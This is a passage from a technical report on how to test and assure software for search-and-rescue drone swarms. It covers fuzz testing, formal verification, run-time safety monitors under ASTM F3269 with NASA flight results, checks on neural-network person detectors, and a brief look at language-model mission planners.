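The records do support some of the explanations. Taylor and colleagues describe a PX4 bug in which two failsafes interacted and caused a crash, though each would probably have passed a test of its own. A drone lost its satellite signal and started the first failsafe. The battery then ran low, which triggered the second. The second could not fly the drone home without a position, so it cancelled the first and left the drone hovering until its battery was almost empty and it crashed.

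The researchers also put five old bugs back into the software and found that the failure of a different sensor from the one in the original report could trigger two of them. After fixing a fault, developers should therefore test similar conditions as well as the reported one.

In the ArduPilot records, 81 of the 228 bugs appeared only with particular settings. This is another reason for a rescue service to test with its own settings.

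### Was the ordinary testing good enough?

Chambers and colleagues consider three possible explanations for the developers' poor result: the missed faults were harmless, the testing was inadequate, or SaFUZZ finds a kind of fault that ordinary testing does not. They reject the first because people's lives depend on the system. They favour the third because the developers' testing, which they consider robust by conventional standards, included automated unit tests, extensive simulation and frequent flights.

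They are right that the faults were serious, as F3 nearly destroyed a drone. The case for the third explanation is weaker, because a team can follow conventional practice and still leave out an obvious check. The specifications cover five states of the mission software and about seven mode commands, including landing, returning home and the various forms of manual control. Trying every command in every state, with three different delays, would take:

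5 × 7 × 3 = 105 runs

At 80 seconds each, those tests would take less than two and a half hours. Such a list would have included the conditions for F1, F2, F5 and probably F3, the four faults that recurred in real flights. The study didn't compare SaFUZZ with such a list or with any rival tool. It shows that the developers had not tried every command in every state, but not that finding the faults required 11,160 tests.

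In SaFUZZ's defence, such lists look obvious mainly in hindsight. An experienced team had worked on Drone Response for years without running one. Much of the benefit may come from the method's first four steps, in which people have to write down the states, the commands and the correct response to each combination. A rescue service can do that work without special software.

The comparison with the developers has other weaknesses. The researchers tested only one system, their own, and their knowledge of it may have helped them choose productive tests. The commit search could have missed a fix that mentioned neither a mode nor a state. Two of the six faults that the developers missed did not recur outdoors, so they may exist only in the simulator. It would be fairer to say that the developers found one of the four faults known to affect the real aircraft.

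There is no full list of the faults in Drone Response, so nobody knows how many SaFUZZ missed. SaFUZZ found F1, the one fault that the developers had also found, but a tool that detects only half of all faults would have an even chance of finding it too.

A better check is to put known faults into the software and count how many the tool finds. In the Avis study, Taylor and colleagues reinserted five serious bugs, and Avis found all five. This result supports a detection rate of at least 55% for similar bugs, with 95% confidence (0.55⁵ is about 5%). The researchers had excluded bugs that needed strong wind or other special conditions, so the rate for all bugs could be lower. A rescue service could ask its supplier to run a similar trial with faults unknown to the testers.

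### Other automated searches

Avis needs less preparation than SaFUZZ because its oracle uses two general rules: the drone must not crash, and it must keep making progress roughly as it does in normal flights. Avis makes sensors fail near mode changes, where software often has to handle a failure differently.

Testing every possible failure would take far too long. A drone that reads seven sensors 1,000 times a second has 127,000 possible combinations of failed sensors and failure time in every second of flight. An 80-second flight would need about 10 million tests, which would take about 26 years if each lasted as long as the flight.

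Concentrating on mode changes worked much better than choosing moments at random. In two hours per mission, Avis found 165 unsafe scenarios in ArduPilot and PX4, compared with five for random testing. A method that uses machine learning to predict which failures are dangerous found two, or 70 when the researchers combined it with Avis's search order. The 165 scenarios were caused by 10 previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed when the paper appeared. However, Avis doesn't vary the pilot's commands, so it wouldn't normally look for a fault such as F2.

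Liang and colleagues used AI agents to search the source code of PX4 and ArduPilot for faults. One agent suggests possible faults, another writes and runs a simulated test for each, and a third reads the flight log to check whether the predicted behaviour occurred. Each test therefore has an oracle (a way to judge its result) specific to the suspected fault.

The agents suggested 428 faults. The system dropped 235 that required hardware such as a camera mount or a winch, and tested the other 193. It reported 147 as probable faults, of which human experts rejected 40 as false alarms. After removing duplicates, the team had 105 previously unknown faults. In 29 of them, different parts of the software had conflicting information about the drone's state, as in the failed pause command. That is a much larger share than in the bug records, but the method may find such faults especially easily because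 it was designed to follow commands from one part of the software to another.

Two of the PX4 faults would concern an incident commander who wants to keep drones out of a valley. If the crew upload a no-fly zone during a mission, PX4 may not check the mission again, and the drone can fly into the zone. This fault affects missions stored in the autopilot. In the six-drone search, the mission software sends the setpoints, so the service would have to test whether that software checks new zones. PX4 can also accept a new home point inside a no-fly zone and later return the drone to it, which could affect any drone that relies on PX4's return function.

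The AI agents need access to the source code, which a manufacturer may not provide. They also needed help finding the relevant parts. In a small trial, the model GPT-5.4 found one fault in all three attempts when given a carefully selected extract, but never when given the complete files. Liang and colleagues expect more powerful models to cope with longer and more complex code.

The researchers also describe the limits of two other fuzzers. PGFuzz requires experts to write the drone's correct behaviour as rules in formal logic, which is slow and prone to mistakes. ADGFuzz looks mainly for faults in how the software assigns values to variables, so it misses many conflicts between states. The researchers based this comparison on how the tools work and did not run them against their own.

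### What a formal proof can add

Unlike fuzz testing, which can only reveal faults, formal verification can show that none are left if its assumptions hold, as in the proof that two approaching drones will stop in time. Engineers describe the software as a mathematical model, state a rule, and use a program to check whether the rule holds in every situation the model allows. If the rule fails, the program can often produce the sequence of events that breaks it.

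For the takeover, the rule could be that the mission software always gives up control within one second of a pilot's request. Drone Response has 28 mission states. Combined with five autopilot modes, they give 140 pairs for one drone, which a computer can check almost instantly. Six drones together have:

140⁶ ≈ 7.5 trillion combinations

Timers, battery levels and lost messages increase the number further. Engineers can reduce it, but Chambers and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for a complete system of this kind, especially one that keeps changing. They did not try formal verification on Drone Response. They think it currently works for small, clearly defined components.

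The model also has to match the real software. The Drone Response team did not know that the system ignored takeovers in STABILIZED mode. If they had built a model from their own understanding, they might have left this behaviour out and proved that every takeover works. Generating the model from the code would avoid that mistake.

The two methods therefore work well together. A service could ask its supplier for a proof of the takeover rule for one drone, then use fuzz testing to look for conditions in which the real software behaves differently from the model.

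| Method | Preparation | Reported cost and result | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every command in every state | Correct response for each combination | About 105 runs, or under 2.5 hours (estimate) | Unusual combinations of events |
| SaFUZZ | Hazard tree, specifications, missions and a decision tree | 248 hours; eight faults, four of them confirmed in flight | Anything outside the specifications; geofences |
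| Avis | Standard missions and small changes to the sensor software | Two hours per mission; 10 unknown bugs | Pilot commands, bad weather |
| AI agents | Source code and a way to run simulated tests | 105 unknown faults; computing cost not reported | Faults that depend on hardware; mission software above the autopilot |
| Formal verification | A precise model and rules | Not measured in these studies | Anything the model leaves out |

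The testing effort can't be compared directly, because the teams tested different software and counted faults differently. For a rescue service with little money, the simple list is the best place to start. SaFUZZ's 248 hours are also practical for a supplier, since ten computers could repeat all the tests in about a day after each software update, with no risk to an aircraft.

### Extending the tests to six drones

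The three SaFUZZ specifications vary the state of one drone at a time. The search also needs tests in which an event affects all six drones, such as the loss of a shared radio link. If each drone can be in any of five states when the event occurs, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. At 80 seconds per test, running them all would take about two weeks.

Many of these combinations are nearly the same. If the drones are interchangeable, it matters how many are taking off or landing, but not which ones. That leaves 210 combinations, which would take less than five hours to test. Avis uses a similar shortcut for spare sensors. With three compasses, it tests five failures instead of 21, because losing the first spare should have the same effect as losing the second.

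Drones are not quite as interchangeable as compasses, since each has its own height, strip of ground and return route. The service could run the 210 tests first, then repeat those in which two drones came closest together, with the drones in different positions. The oracle should check every drone separately, so that a test fails if one drone does not respond to its pilot, even if the other five return safely.

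## Limiting unverified software with a run-time monitor

Even thorough testing will leave some faults in the complex mission software, and every update can add more. Run-time assurance limits the harm these faults can do. A small, carefully checked program monitors the mission software in flight and switches control to a simple backup when the aircraft gets too close to a safety limit. Developers then have less to prove about the mission software, because the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor and the backup.

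In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace run-time monitoring to the Simplex architecture of the late 1990s, in which a dependable controller protects a more capable but less trusted one. Some F-16 fighters carry a version in which the pilot is the component that can't be fully verified. The system lets the pilot fly until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then pulls up and returns control.

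### How control passes to the backup

Suppose a fault in the mission software sends one of the six search drones towards the edge of its approved area.

1. The mission software sends a setpoint beyond the edge.
2. An input manager checks the position and speed data for missing, impossible or contradictory values.
3. The monitor calculates that the drone will soon be unable to stop in time.
4. The monitor tells the switch to ignore the mission software's setpoints.
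5. The backup brakes and holds the drone in place, or flies it home.
6. If the mission software starts sending acceptable commands again, the monitor may return control to it.

The main standard for this arrangement is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers any "complex function", meaning hardware or software that nobody developed to accepted aviation practices. The designer has to show different things about each part:

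| Part | In the search | What the designer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Mission software | No proof that it is correct |
| Input manager | Checks on position, speed and battery data | Bad data does not reach the monitor or the backup unnoticed |
| Monitor | Compares the drone's state with its limits | It detects danger early enough for the backup to work |
| Switch | Passes on one set of commands | Exactly one source is in control at all times, and the change does not upset the aircraft |
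| Backup | Hover, return or landing | It is ready whenever the monitor selects it, and keeps the aircraft within its limits |

Neogi, Young and Dill stress in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that the response a monitor triggers must be as well assured as the monitor itself. But in the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), developers' most common way to handle a violation was to notify the human operator (30%), compared with 16% for an autonomous action. A notification may come too late if the pilot is helping another of the six drones.

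The monitor's code can also contain mistakes. NASA has written drone monitors in Copilot, a language in which engineers state a rule and a compiler turns it into C code. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that proves that the C code raises an alarm exactly when the written rule requires one. While testing the tool, they found several bugs in Copilot, including one that made the generated code give the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. NASA's Langley Research Center used the tool for monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal.

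The proof assumes that the compiler correctly translates the C code into machine code. By default, it covers only whether both versions perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, not whether rounding errors matter. It also cannot show that the rule is a good one. For example, a monitor that correctly enforces a distance of 5 metres from trees will not protect a drone that needs 12.5 metres to stop.

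### Setting the switching boundary

F3269 uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and if it does, the run-time assurance has failed. The backup takes over at the inner limit, or trigger threshold. The gap between the two must allow for measurement error and for the time needed to detect the problem, switch to the backup and recover.

For the edge of the search area, the gap is:

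gap = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error

Suppose the monitor checks the position every 0.5 seconds, the switch takes another 0.2 seconds, the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and its position estimate can be wrong by 3 metres. At the search speed of 10 metres per second, the gap is 7 + 12.5 + 3 = 22.5 metres. At the drone's top speed of 25 metres per second, it is almost 99 metres.

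A fixed threshold would have to use the larger figure, because faulty software might exceed 10 metres per second. In an approved area 1 km square, a 99-metre strip along every edge covers more than a third of the ground. If the monitor recalculates the threshold from the current speed, the strip shrinks to 22.5 metres during normal searching and covers 9%. F3269 allows both kinds of threshold but warns that changing thresholds may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

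A formula is less useful if nobody knows exactly how the aircraft will respond. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes calibrating a monitor on simulated flights so that it warns a test pilot early enough to abandon a manoeuvre. A similar method could set limits for a search drone in gusty wind, but its reliability would depend on how well the simulator reproduces gusts.

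### What else F3269 requires

The designer must determine the system's coverage, which is the range of conditions in which a monitor can detect a problem and a backup can deal with it. If the monitor recognises dangerous drift in winds of up to 15 metres per second but the backup can hold the drone steady only up to 10, coverage ends at 10. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that for conditions outside this range, the designer must add monitors or backups, or rule out flying.

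The designer must also measure every delay from the sensor to the completed recovery, and ensure that the system detects and handles failures of its own parts. F3269 recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. One way to prevent chattering is to use different limits for taking control and giving it back. For example, a monitor could stop a drone 15 metres from a tree and let the mission software continue only once the drone is 20 metres away.

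The monitor, switch and backup need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them. A service therefore still needs careful development, but for much less code. Developers can then update the mission software after approval with few changes to the certification evidence. This would help a team whose frequent updates keep resetting its count of flight hours.

An update to the mission software can still make the drone less safe, even if the monitor is unchanged. Suppose the software gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. On average, one will get through every 100,000 hours. If an update makes dangerous commands ten times as frequent, one will get through every 10,000 hours. F3269 also tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for poor software.

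### NASA's flight tests

NASA's Langley Research Center tested these ideas in more than 100 flights. Young, Ancel and colleagues describe scenarios that simulated uses such as reconnaissance and fire management. The aircraft was a 13.2 kg eight-rotor drone with an ordinary ArduPilot autopilot. A separate onboard system monitored for hazards and could command the autopilot to change flight mode.

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes two sets of test flights. In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the run-time assurance system only recorded its decisions. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, the autopilot carried out those decisions. The test range had no buildings or crowds, so the team added virtual ones to the software.

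| Hazard | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Building or tree | Closer than 50 feet (15 metres) | Hover |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Lost pilot radio | Control signal below a minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure level of six satellites or 10 metres of uncertainty | Land immediately |
| Straying out of bounds | If the power failed, the drone would fall across the boundary | Land immediately |
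| Danger to people below | Combination of the chance of losing control and the likely harm | Fly to a landing point or land immediately |

If several hazards occurred together, landing immediately took priority over flying to a landing point, which took priority over hovering. The boundary monitor had its own satellite receiver. To create a risk of losing control without damaging the aircraft, NASA told the software that there was a constant wind of 8 metres per second, which made a loss of control "probable".

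The system intervened four times during Flight 97. The drone first hovered when it came too close to a virtual building. The pilot flew it past and restored automatic flight, and the drone hovered again at another building. Later, it approached a dense virtual crowd while also near a building. The system ordered it to a landing point, which correctly took priority over hovering. At the last test point, the drone was between two buildings and above a crowd where a crash would do even more harm. The system ordered it to land immediately, and the pilot took back control within seconds.

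The system followed its rules every time, but the last response would be dangerous over real people. As the likely harm increased, it switched from flying away from the crowd to descending into it. Landing could make sense for a drone that is about to fall, since it would hit people less hard in a controlled descent, but this drone was healthy. Descending from 30 metres at 1 metre per second takes 30 seconds. In that time, the drone could fly 150 metres at the 5 metres per second on NASA's checklist.

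In flight 115, the system made the drone hover twice, diverted it to a landing point three times and ordered it to land once because of a low battery. The autopilot's own failsafe also sent the drone towards a landing point when the telemetry signal briefly weakened. After the battery warning, the pilot overrode the landing and flew the drone back towards its launch point. Returning earlier would probably be a better automatic response for a search drone over rough ground.

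Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot obeyed almost immediately and as expected in almost all cases. *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) includes notes on some flights that went less smoothly. In flight 98, the pilot hovered over the last waypoint expecting the system to order a landing, but it never did. In flight 96, the drone switched to landing as soon as the pilot selected automatic flight. The notes don't explain either event, and neither publication counts missed hazards or false alarms across all the flights.

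Before the flights, the team also tested the decision software on the ground. Neogi and colleagues describe more than 90,000 possible test cases, of which 472 were relevant failures. Removing duplicates left 92. The team ran all 92, corrected the design errors it found, and reran the cases with an independent check of the results.

The flights are good evidence that a separate computer can detect several hazards and command a small drone in time. They are weaker evidence for complete run-time assurance, because the backup used the ordinary autopilot's own modes and a fault in the autopilot could have disabled it too. Ancel and colleagues say that a full version would have an independent, highly assured controller, and that the virtual hazards were good for verification but not enough for full validation.

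A service would also need to recalculate the thresholds. With position checks twice a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 5 metres per second stops within 5.6 metres, well inside NASA's 15-metre limit. At 10 metres per second, it could need 17.5 metres to stop, so it could hit the tree.

### A design for search swarms

NASA tested run-time assurance on one aircraft at a time. The Mälardalen University design, published in August 2026 as *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, applies it to drones that search together. When a monitor limits one drone, the others receive the reason and take over its work.

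Each drone has two flight computers for basic control and a less trusted mission computer for the swarm software. The run-time monitor runs on separate hardware with its own communication channel, so a flood of messages on the main network cannot block its commands. It checks for a regular signal from the swarm software and puts the drone into a safe state if the signal stops.

The monitor enforces three "contracts". Each is a rule that applies as long as the monitor has power and its sensors or radio work.

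| Contract | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor's speed differs too much from its command, or the battery voltage is too low | Propulsion becomes "degraded", and the monitor limits the drone's speed |
| Navigation | The satellite positions are too unfavourable for a reliable fix | Navigation becomes "failed", and the drone lands |
| Communication | The signal from the other drones is too weak or arrives too late | Communication becomes "failed", and the drone returns to base |

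The three conditions form the drone's health vector. A drone with a bad motor, for example, sends the others "nominal, degraded, nominal". They can plan around it without data on motor currents or voltages.

In the paper's example, a short circuit reduces one motor's thrust by 40%. The monitor should detect this within 50 milliseconds. By 100 milliseconds, it should have changed how the drone uses its remaining motors and limited its speed. The drone broadcasts its new health vector by 200 milliseconds, and its neighbours agree on a new division of the search by 500 milliseconds.

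The drones divide the work by bidding for tasks, and the lowest bid wins. A healthy drone's bid depends on its distance from the task. For example, if drone D is 100 metres from an unsearched strip and drone A is 300 metres away, then at one point per metre D bids 100, A bids 300, and D wins. If D's motor is degraded, its bid for any task that needs agility, such as searching the strip, becomes infinite, so A gets the strip. D can still bid for simpler work, such as hovering as a radio relay, with a fixed penalty added to its bid.

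### Where the 99.91% comes from

The paper aims for no more than one uncontrolled crash per 10 million flight hours for each drone. It assumes that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's hardware causes a dangerous failure once in 100 million hours. If the monitor catches a share C of the flight-computer faults, the crash rate is:

crashes per hour = 1/10,000 × (1 − C) + 1/100,000,000

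For this to stay below 1 in 10 million, the monitor can miss at most 9 of every 10,000 faults:

1 − C < (0.0000001 − 0.00000001) / 0.0001 = 0.0009, so C > 99.91%

The result depends heavily on the target rate for loss of control. At SAIL IV, the level used in the paper, SORA allows one loss of control per 10,000 hours. If technical faults cause a tenth of all losses, as EASA assumes at SAIL III, the limit for those faults is one loss per 100,000 hours. The table uses the same formula for each target. Its last column gives the number of artificial faults the monitor would have to catch, without missing any, to show the required coverage with 95% confidence.

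| Crash rate allowed | Coverage needed | Test faults caught without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 90% | 29 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 99.91% | About 3,300 |

The researchers chose the strictest of these targets because SORA requires recognised airworthiness standards at SAIL IV, and because a drone that loses control out of sight could leave its area or hit another drone. Those are sensible reasons to set a stricter target than SORA's limit, but a service could choose to accept 1 in 100,000. It could then test its monitor in an afternoon, provided the test faults resembled real ones.

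The formula also covers only hardware faults in the flight computer, not errors in the swarm software, which are the main reason for having the monitor.

### Three errors in the calculations

**Reaction time.** The paper sets a limit of 100 milliseconds for detecting a motor fault and responding. It derives this from the time a drone takes to tip by 30 degrees, after which it may be uncontrollable. With the sample figures of 60 newtons of uneven thrust, an arm 0.5 metres long and a resistance to rolling of 0.25 kg·m²:

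angular acceleration = 60 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 120 radians per second squared

time = √(2 × 0.524 / 120) = 0.093 seconds

The drone therefore has only 93 milliseconds to react, so a monitor that takes the permitted 100 is too slow. Sixty newtons is an extreme case. Each motor of a hovering 10 kg hexacopter produces about 16 newtons, so losing 40% of one motor's thrust leaves about 280 milliseconds. But a safety limit should cover the worst case, and the paper's range for the time available starts at 80 milliseconds.

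The paper's hazard table allows one collision involving several drones in the swarm per billion hours. But the paper uses a weaker limit, one per 10 million hours, when it checks whether the monitor can contain faulty flight paths from the swarm software. With 99.91% coverage, the weaker limit allows the software to send a dangerous path about once in 9,000 hours. The stricter limit allows this only once in 900,000 hours, and a developer who could prove the software met that rate would have little need for a monitor.

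According to the paper, the monitor checks flight paths against the contracts, but none of the three contracts includes the distance to another drone. The collision-avoidance software runs on the same mission computer as the swarm planner, so one computer failure could disable both.

After a fault, the drone flies home for up to 10 minutes, during which a second failure could occur. The paper multiplies one failure per 10,000 hours by a sixth of an hour to get 0.000017, which it describes as below the target of one per 10 million hours. But 0.000017 is larger than 1 in 10 million, and it is a probability for one flight home, not a rate per hour. Multiplying it by the rate at which drones enter this state, about once per 10,000 hours, gives one second failure per 600 million hours. That is well below the target, so the paper's conclusion is still correct. The rate would also be below the target,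 at about one per 200 million hours, if the damaged drone stayed up as a relay for the rest of a 30-minute battery.

### What the design would need before a rescue service could use it

Nobody has built the system. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed both the monitor's coverage and its independence from the mission computer, and that a shared power supply or clock could make the monitor and computer fail together. Neogi and colleagues advise caution with such numbers because unforeseen interactions and rare events make it hard to validate risk estimates for unbuilt systems.

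The monitor also relies partly on what other modules report about themselves. For example, the flight-control software reports when a motor isn't responding properly. If that software freezes or wrongly reports that the motor is normal, the monitor may miss the fault. A builder could give the monitor its own motor-speed sensors, but these would add weight and wiring.

Weight is a problem because the design is for drones heavier than 10 kg. With 0.5-metre arms, such a drone measures more than 1 metre between its blade tips, which puts it in a higher SORA ground risk class. The search over hill farms would then move from SAIL II to SAIL III. A service with small quadcopters could still use the health vector and the bidding, with a simpler monitor.

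### Objections and replies

A monitor may share the errors of the software it watches. If both use the same satellite receiver and its position is wrong by 20 metres, the drone can cross its boundary without an alarm. NASA's separate receiver protects against a fault in the other receiver, but a ridge can block the same satellites for both. F3269 therefore requires consistency checks, such as comparing the change in the receiver's reported position with the movement measured by the accelerometers. A slow drift may still pass this check, so the boundary needs a margin for it.

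The usual fallbacks are unsafe in some places. Above a burning building, hovering keeps the drone in the heat, landing destroys it, and PX4's return mode may first climb through the smoke. Above a packed street, every landing is dangerous. F3269 rules out flights in such places unless the designer finds a backup that works there. Over the fire, the backup could be a short flight back the way the drone came. For a crowd, the planner could keep the drone within reach of an empty roof or car park, and the monitor could send it there while it still flies well. In flight 102, NASA's system selected a diversion rather than letting the drone descend onto a virtual crowd.

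Needless interventions can also disrupt a search. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most earlier work on monitors focuses on keeping the vehicle safe rather than on whether it can still complete its mission. If each search drone's monitor raised a false alarm once every 10 flight hours on average, the chance of at least one during the 12 aircraft-hours would be 70%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require no more than one false alarm per 234 flight hours. A service can accept more false alarms if the monitor's response is mild. A ten-second hover hardly affects the search, but a flight home may leave the missing person's valley unsearched.

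The hardest objection to answer for a swarm is that monitors can protect each drone and still endanger the group. If the radio network fails, the communication contract sends all six drones home at once. The Mälardalen design gives each drone a fixed height for the return, but under a 200-foot ceiling the heights are only 24 feet apart. F3269 offers little help because it was written with a single monitored system in mind. It allows several only if they do not compete to control the same output, a condition six drones meet even when they are flying towards the same point.

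Each monitor could also have a separation rule, such as braking when another drone comes within the 52 metres needed for a head-on stop. That rule fails if losing the radio link also cuts off the neighbours' positions, so the return routes must be far enough apart without it. The service can test this by simulating the 210 combinations of drone states with the monitors on and off, and checking whether the monitors create a new hazard by bringing any two drones closer together.

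## Checking learned perception and mission planning

A monitor can stop a drone 15 metres from a tree because distance is a number that software can compare with a limit. The software that looks for the missing person is harder to check. It usually relies on a neural network, a program with millions of numerical settings that a computer adjusts during training, using labelled example images. Nobody writes a requirement defining "a person lying down seen from 60 metres", so testers have no definition to check the finished network against.

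*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes further problems from the point of view of aircraft and equipment manufacturers. Engineers cannot interpret the network's individual settings, so they cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it. Code coverage, a standard measure of how much of a program the tests have run, is also useless. Every image exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

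Evidence that the software detects people reliably has to come from how varied the test images are, the errors that testers measure, and monitoring in flight. No service can test every combination of conditions. Seven postures, three heights, four kinds of ground, three kinds of light and three degrees of cover make 756 combinations. Testing each with 29 people, enough to show a 90% detection rate if the software misses nobody, would take almost 22,000 trials. The service has to test the combinations it expects most often and treat the others as unproven.

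### NASA's Aerial AId project

NASA tried to build a detector with this kind of evidence for drones that fly to medical emergencies. *Aerial AId Closeout Report* (Slagel, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) describes what the project achieved. NASA had planned for it to last two years but closed it after nine months because the programme that funded it was ending. Emergency services had told the team that the number of people at a scene was the most useful thing a drone could report. The team added posture as a rough sign of who needs help, since someone walking is probably not the most urgent patient.

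The team filmed its own images in two places:

| | Langley, March 2024 | Kennedy Space Center, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Skydio 2 drone | Helicopter with colour and infrared cameras |
| Height | Mostly 50 to 200 feet | About 50 metres (164 feet) |
| Subjects | Four people and a crash-test dummy | 11 people, nine of them in their twenties |
| Ground | Grass, concrete path | Grass, beach |
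| Labelled images | 1,598 | 5,090, with more to come |

Slagel and colleagues report that the whole dataset has about 10,000 images, although these two batches add up to 6,688. More than half of the Langley flights filmed only the dummy, which could not move or stand. All the Kennedy participants were white. Neither site provided forest, snow or rocky slopes, where a rescue service might do much of its searching.

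The team's image selection at Langley introduced another bias. To avoid searching more than 90,000 video frames by hand, the team used YOLO, a popular family of image detectors, to find the frames with people in them. YOLO missed several people, so the first labelled set left out some of the hardest cases. Testing a detector on such a set makes it look better than it is. At Kennedy, YOLO worked so poorly on groups of people that the team and volunteers labelled every fifth frame by hand.

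Two other sources filled some of the gaps. The first, a public dataset called NOMAD, has 42,825 frames of 100 actors aged 18 to 78, who walk, lie down and hide at 12 locations, 10 to 90 metres from the camera. It is the closest match to the six-drone search. The second is a program the team wrote to generate and label artificial scenes. Its virtual camera points almost straight down from about 15 metres, so the scenes don't show how a person looks from 60 metres.

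### What went wrong with general-purpose models

Developers had trained the standard version of YOLO on everyday photographs taken from the ground. On aerial video, it missed people, labelled a barn roof as a bench and reported a giraffe. When a drone flew past a wrecked campsite, the label switched several times between "kite" and "person", and the box around the supposed person was far too big for a human.

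Camera movement causes some of this flickering, which the team calls "classification thrashing". In one case, however, the model switched between labelling a man "standing" and "laying" because he was standing and signalling to the drone, and it had no category for signalling. More pictures of people standing and lying down would not have fixed this.

The team's own design had two stages. The first was a YOLO model retrained on aerial images, which drew a box around each person and estimated their posture. The second located body points inside the box, such as the shoulders, hips and knees, and estimated the posture again from their positions. A disagreement between the stages would be a warning. In one test image, the first stage labelled a person as walking while the body points suggested someone lying down. The team had not finished the rules for interpreting the body points when the project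 closed.

The retrained models did better on aerial images, but Slagel and colleagues point out that the test images came from the same flights, place and drone as the training images. A rescue service should ask its supplier for results from a site that contributed no training images.

| Planned step | Status at closeout |
|---|---|
| Film people from the air | Done at two sites |
| Label and release the images | Partly labelled, not yet ready for public release |
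| Detect people and their posture | Prototype, not ready for use |
| Monitor the detector | Working prototype, on a different detector |
| Build the onboard computer and camera unit | Most parts chosen, unit not built |
| Demonstrate the system in flight | Not done |
| Run field tests with emergency services | Not done |

### How the monitors work

The monitoring prototype checked a detector of pedestrians and cars instead of the posture detector. It kept the last ten frames in memory and measured the blur, contrast, shadow and rain in each image, along with the size and position of each box. Three small networks then estimated how far to trust each detection. One of them predicted this score:

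score = overlap between the predicted box and the true box × (1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong)

A correctly labelled box that overlaps the true one by 70% scores 0.7, and a wrongly labelled box scores 0. The true box is unknown in flight, so the monitor predicts the score from the image measurements. The operator sees the predicted score as a colour between green and red, and a box in a doubtful position appears more transparent. Like the detector, these monitors learned from labelled images, so unfamiliar ground could mislead both.

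Simpler checks avoid that problem. The team proposed, but did not build, one that compares the size of a box with the drone's altitude. The camera and lens the team considered would show 44 pixels per metre of ground from 30 metres up. At the same camera angle, that falls to about 14.5 from 91 metres (300 feet), so a box 100 pixels long would cover almost 7 metres, which is too long for a person. Other proposed checks would flag labels that flicker, people who appear in only a few frames, and images washed out by bright light.

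When a monitor raises a warning, the near-term fallback is for a human to look at the image. This works for false sightings, but most monitors check the bounding boxes that the detector draws, and it draws none around a person it misses. Only the image-quality checks can help in that case. If the image is blurred or washed out, the software could mark that strip of ground as unsearched.

The geometry also limits how high the drones can fly. The team took 24 pixels per metre as the minimum for reliable identification, but its preferred camera and lens would give only 22 at 60 metres. At that height, the search drones would need a longer lens, which covers a narrower strip, or a higher-resolution camera.

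The project also tried formal proof. The team wrote a mathematical definition of convolution, a small calculation that image networks repeat across the whole picture. This can help show that software performs the calculation correctly, but not that the network detects people correctly. The team also proved a general rule for systems with a monitor and a backup. Such a system stays safe if it starts safe, if the main controller keeps it safe between checks and leaves it in a state the backup can handle, and if the backup can then keep it safe indefinitely. The team applied the rule to simple flight-control examples. Applying it to a person detector would require a definition of a correct detection, which nobody can write.

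### From one frame to one pass

Suppliers often state how well a detector does on single images, but a rescue service needs to know the chance of finding someone as the drone flies past. Suppose the camera sees 60 metres of ground along the flight path. At 10 metres per second, a person stays in view for six seconds. If the software checks five frames a second, it has 30 chances. Assume that it detects a half-hidden person in only 20% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection would be:

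1 − (1 − 0.2)³⁰ = 99.9%

Frames are not independent, however. The bush that hides the person in one frame still hides them a fifth of a second later. The same 20% average can therefore give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance of finding the person in one pass | After a second, identical pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 frames are independent | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Frames within each second give the same result, so there are six independent looks | 74% | 93% |
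| The detector sees half of all people in 40% of frames and never sees the other half | 50% | 50% |

In the last case, flying the same line again wastes battery. The crew would do better to approach from another direction, use a thermal camera or send people on foot. A service cannot tell from a per-frame rate which case applies, so it should test detection by the pass, hiding volunteers in different places, flying over each one once, and recording whether the software found them.

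Reducing false alarms also makes the search more likely to miss someone. In 12 aircraft-hours, the software checks 216,000 frames. With one false alarm per 1,000 frames, the crew would get one every 33 seconds, or somewhat less often if the same rock caused several in a row. Requiring a detection in two separate looks would remove many of these, but in the six-look case it would cut the chance of finding the person from 74% to 34%. It would be safer to put brief detections in a queue for someone other than the pilot to review.

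### Language models that plan the search

If a drone spots a red hat in a lake, someone has to decide whether the other drones should leave their strips and search the shore. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, give much of this decision-making to GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Their system, CAIRN, is meant to run on Drone Response, the platform in which SaFUZZ found faults.

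One test shows why such a model needs limits. When asked whether a picture of a damaged blue and black bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, the model answered yes once and no once.

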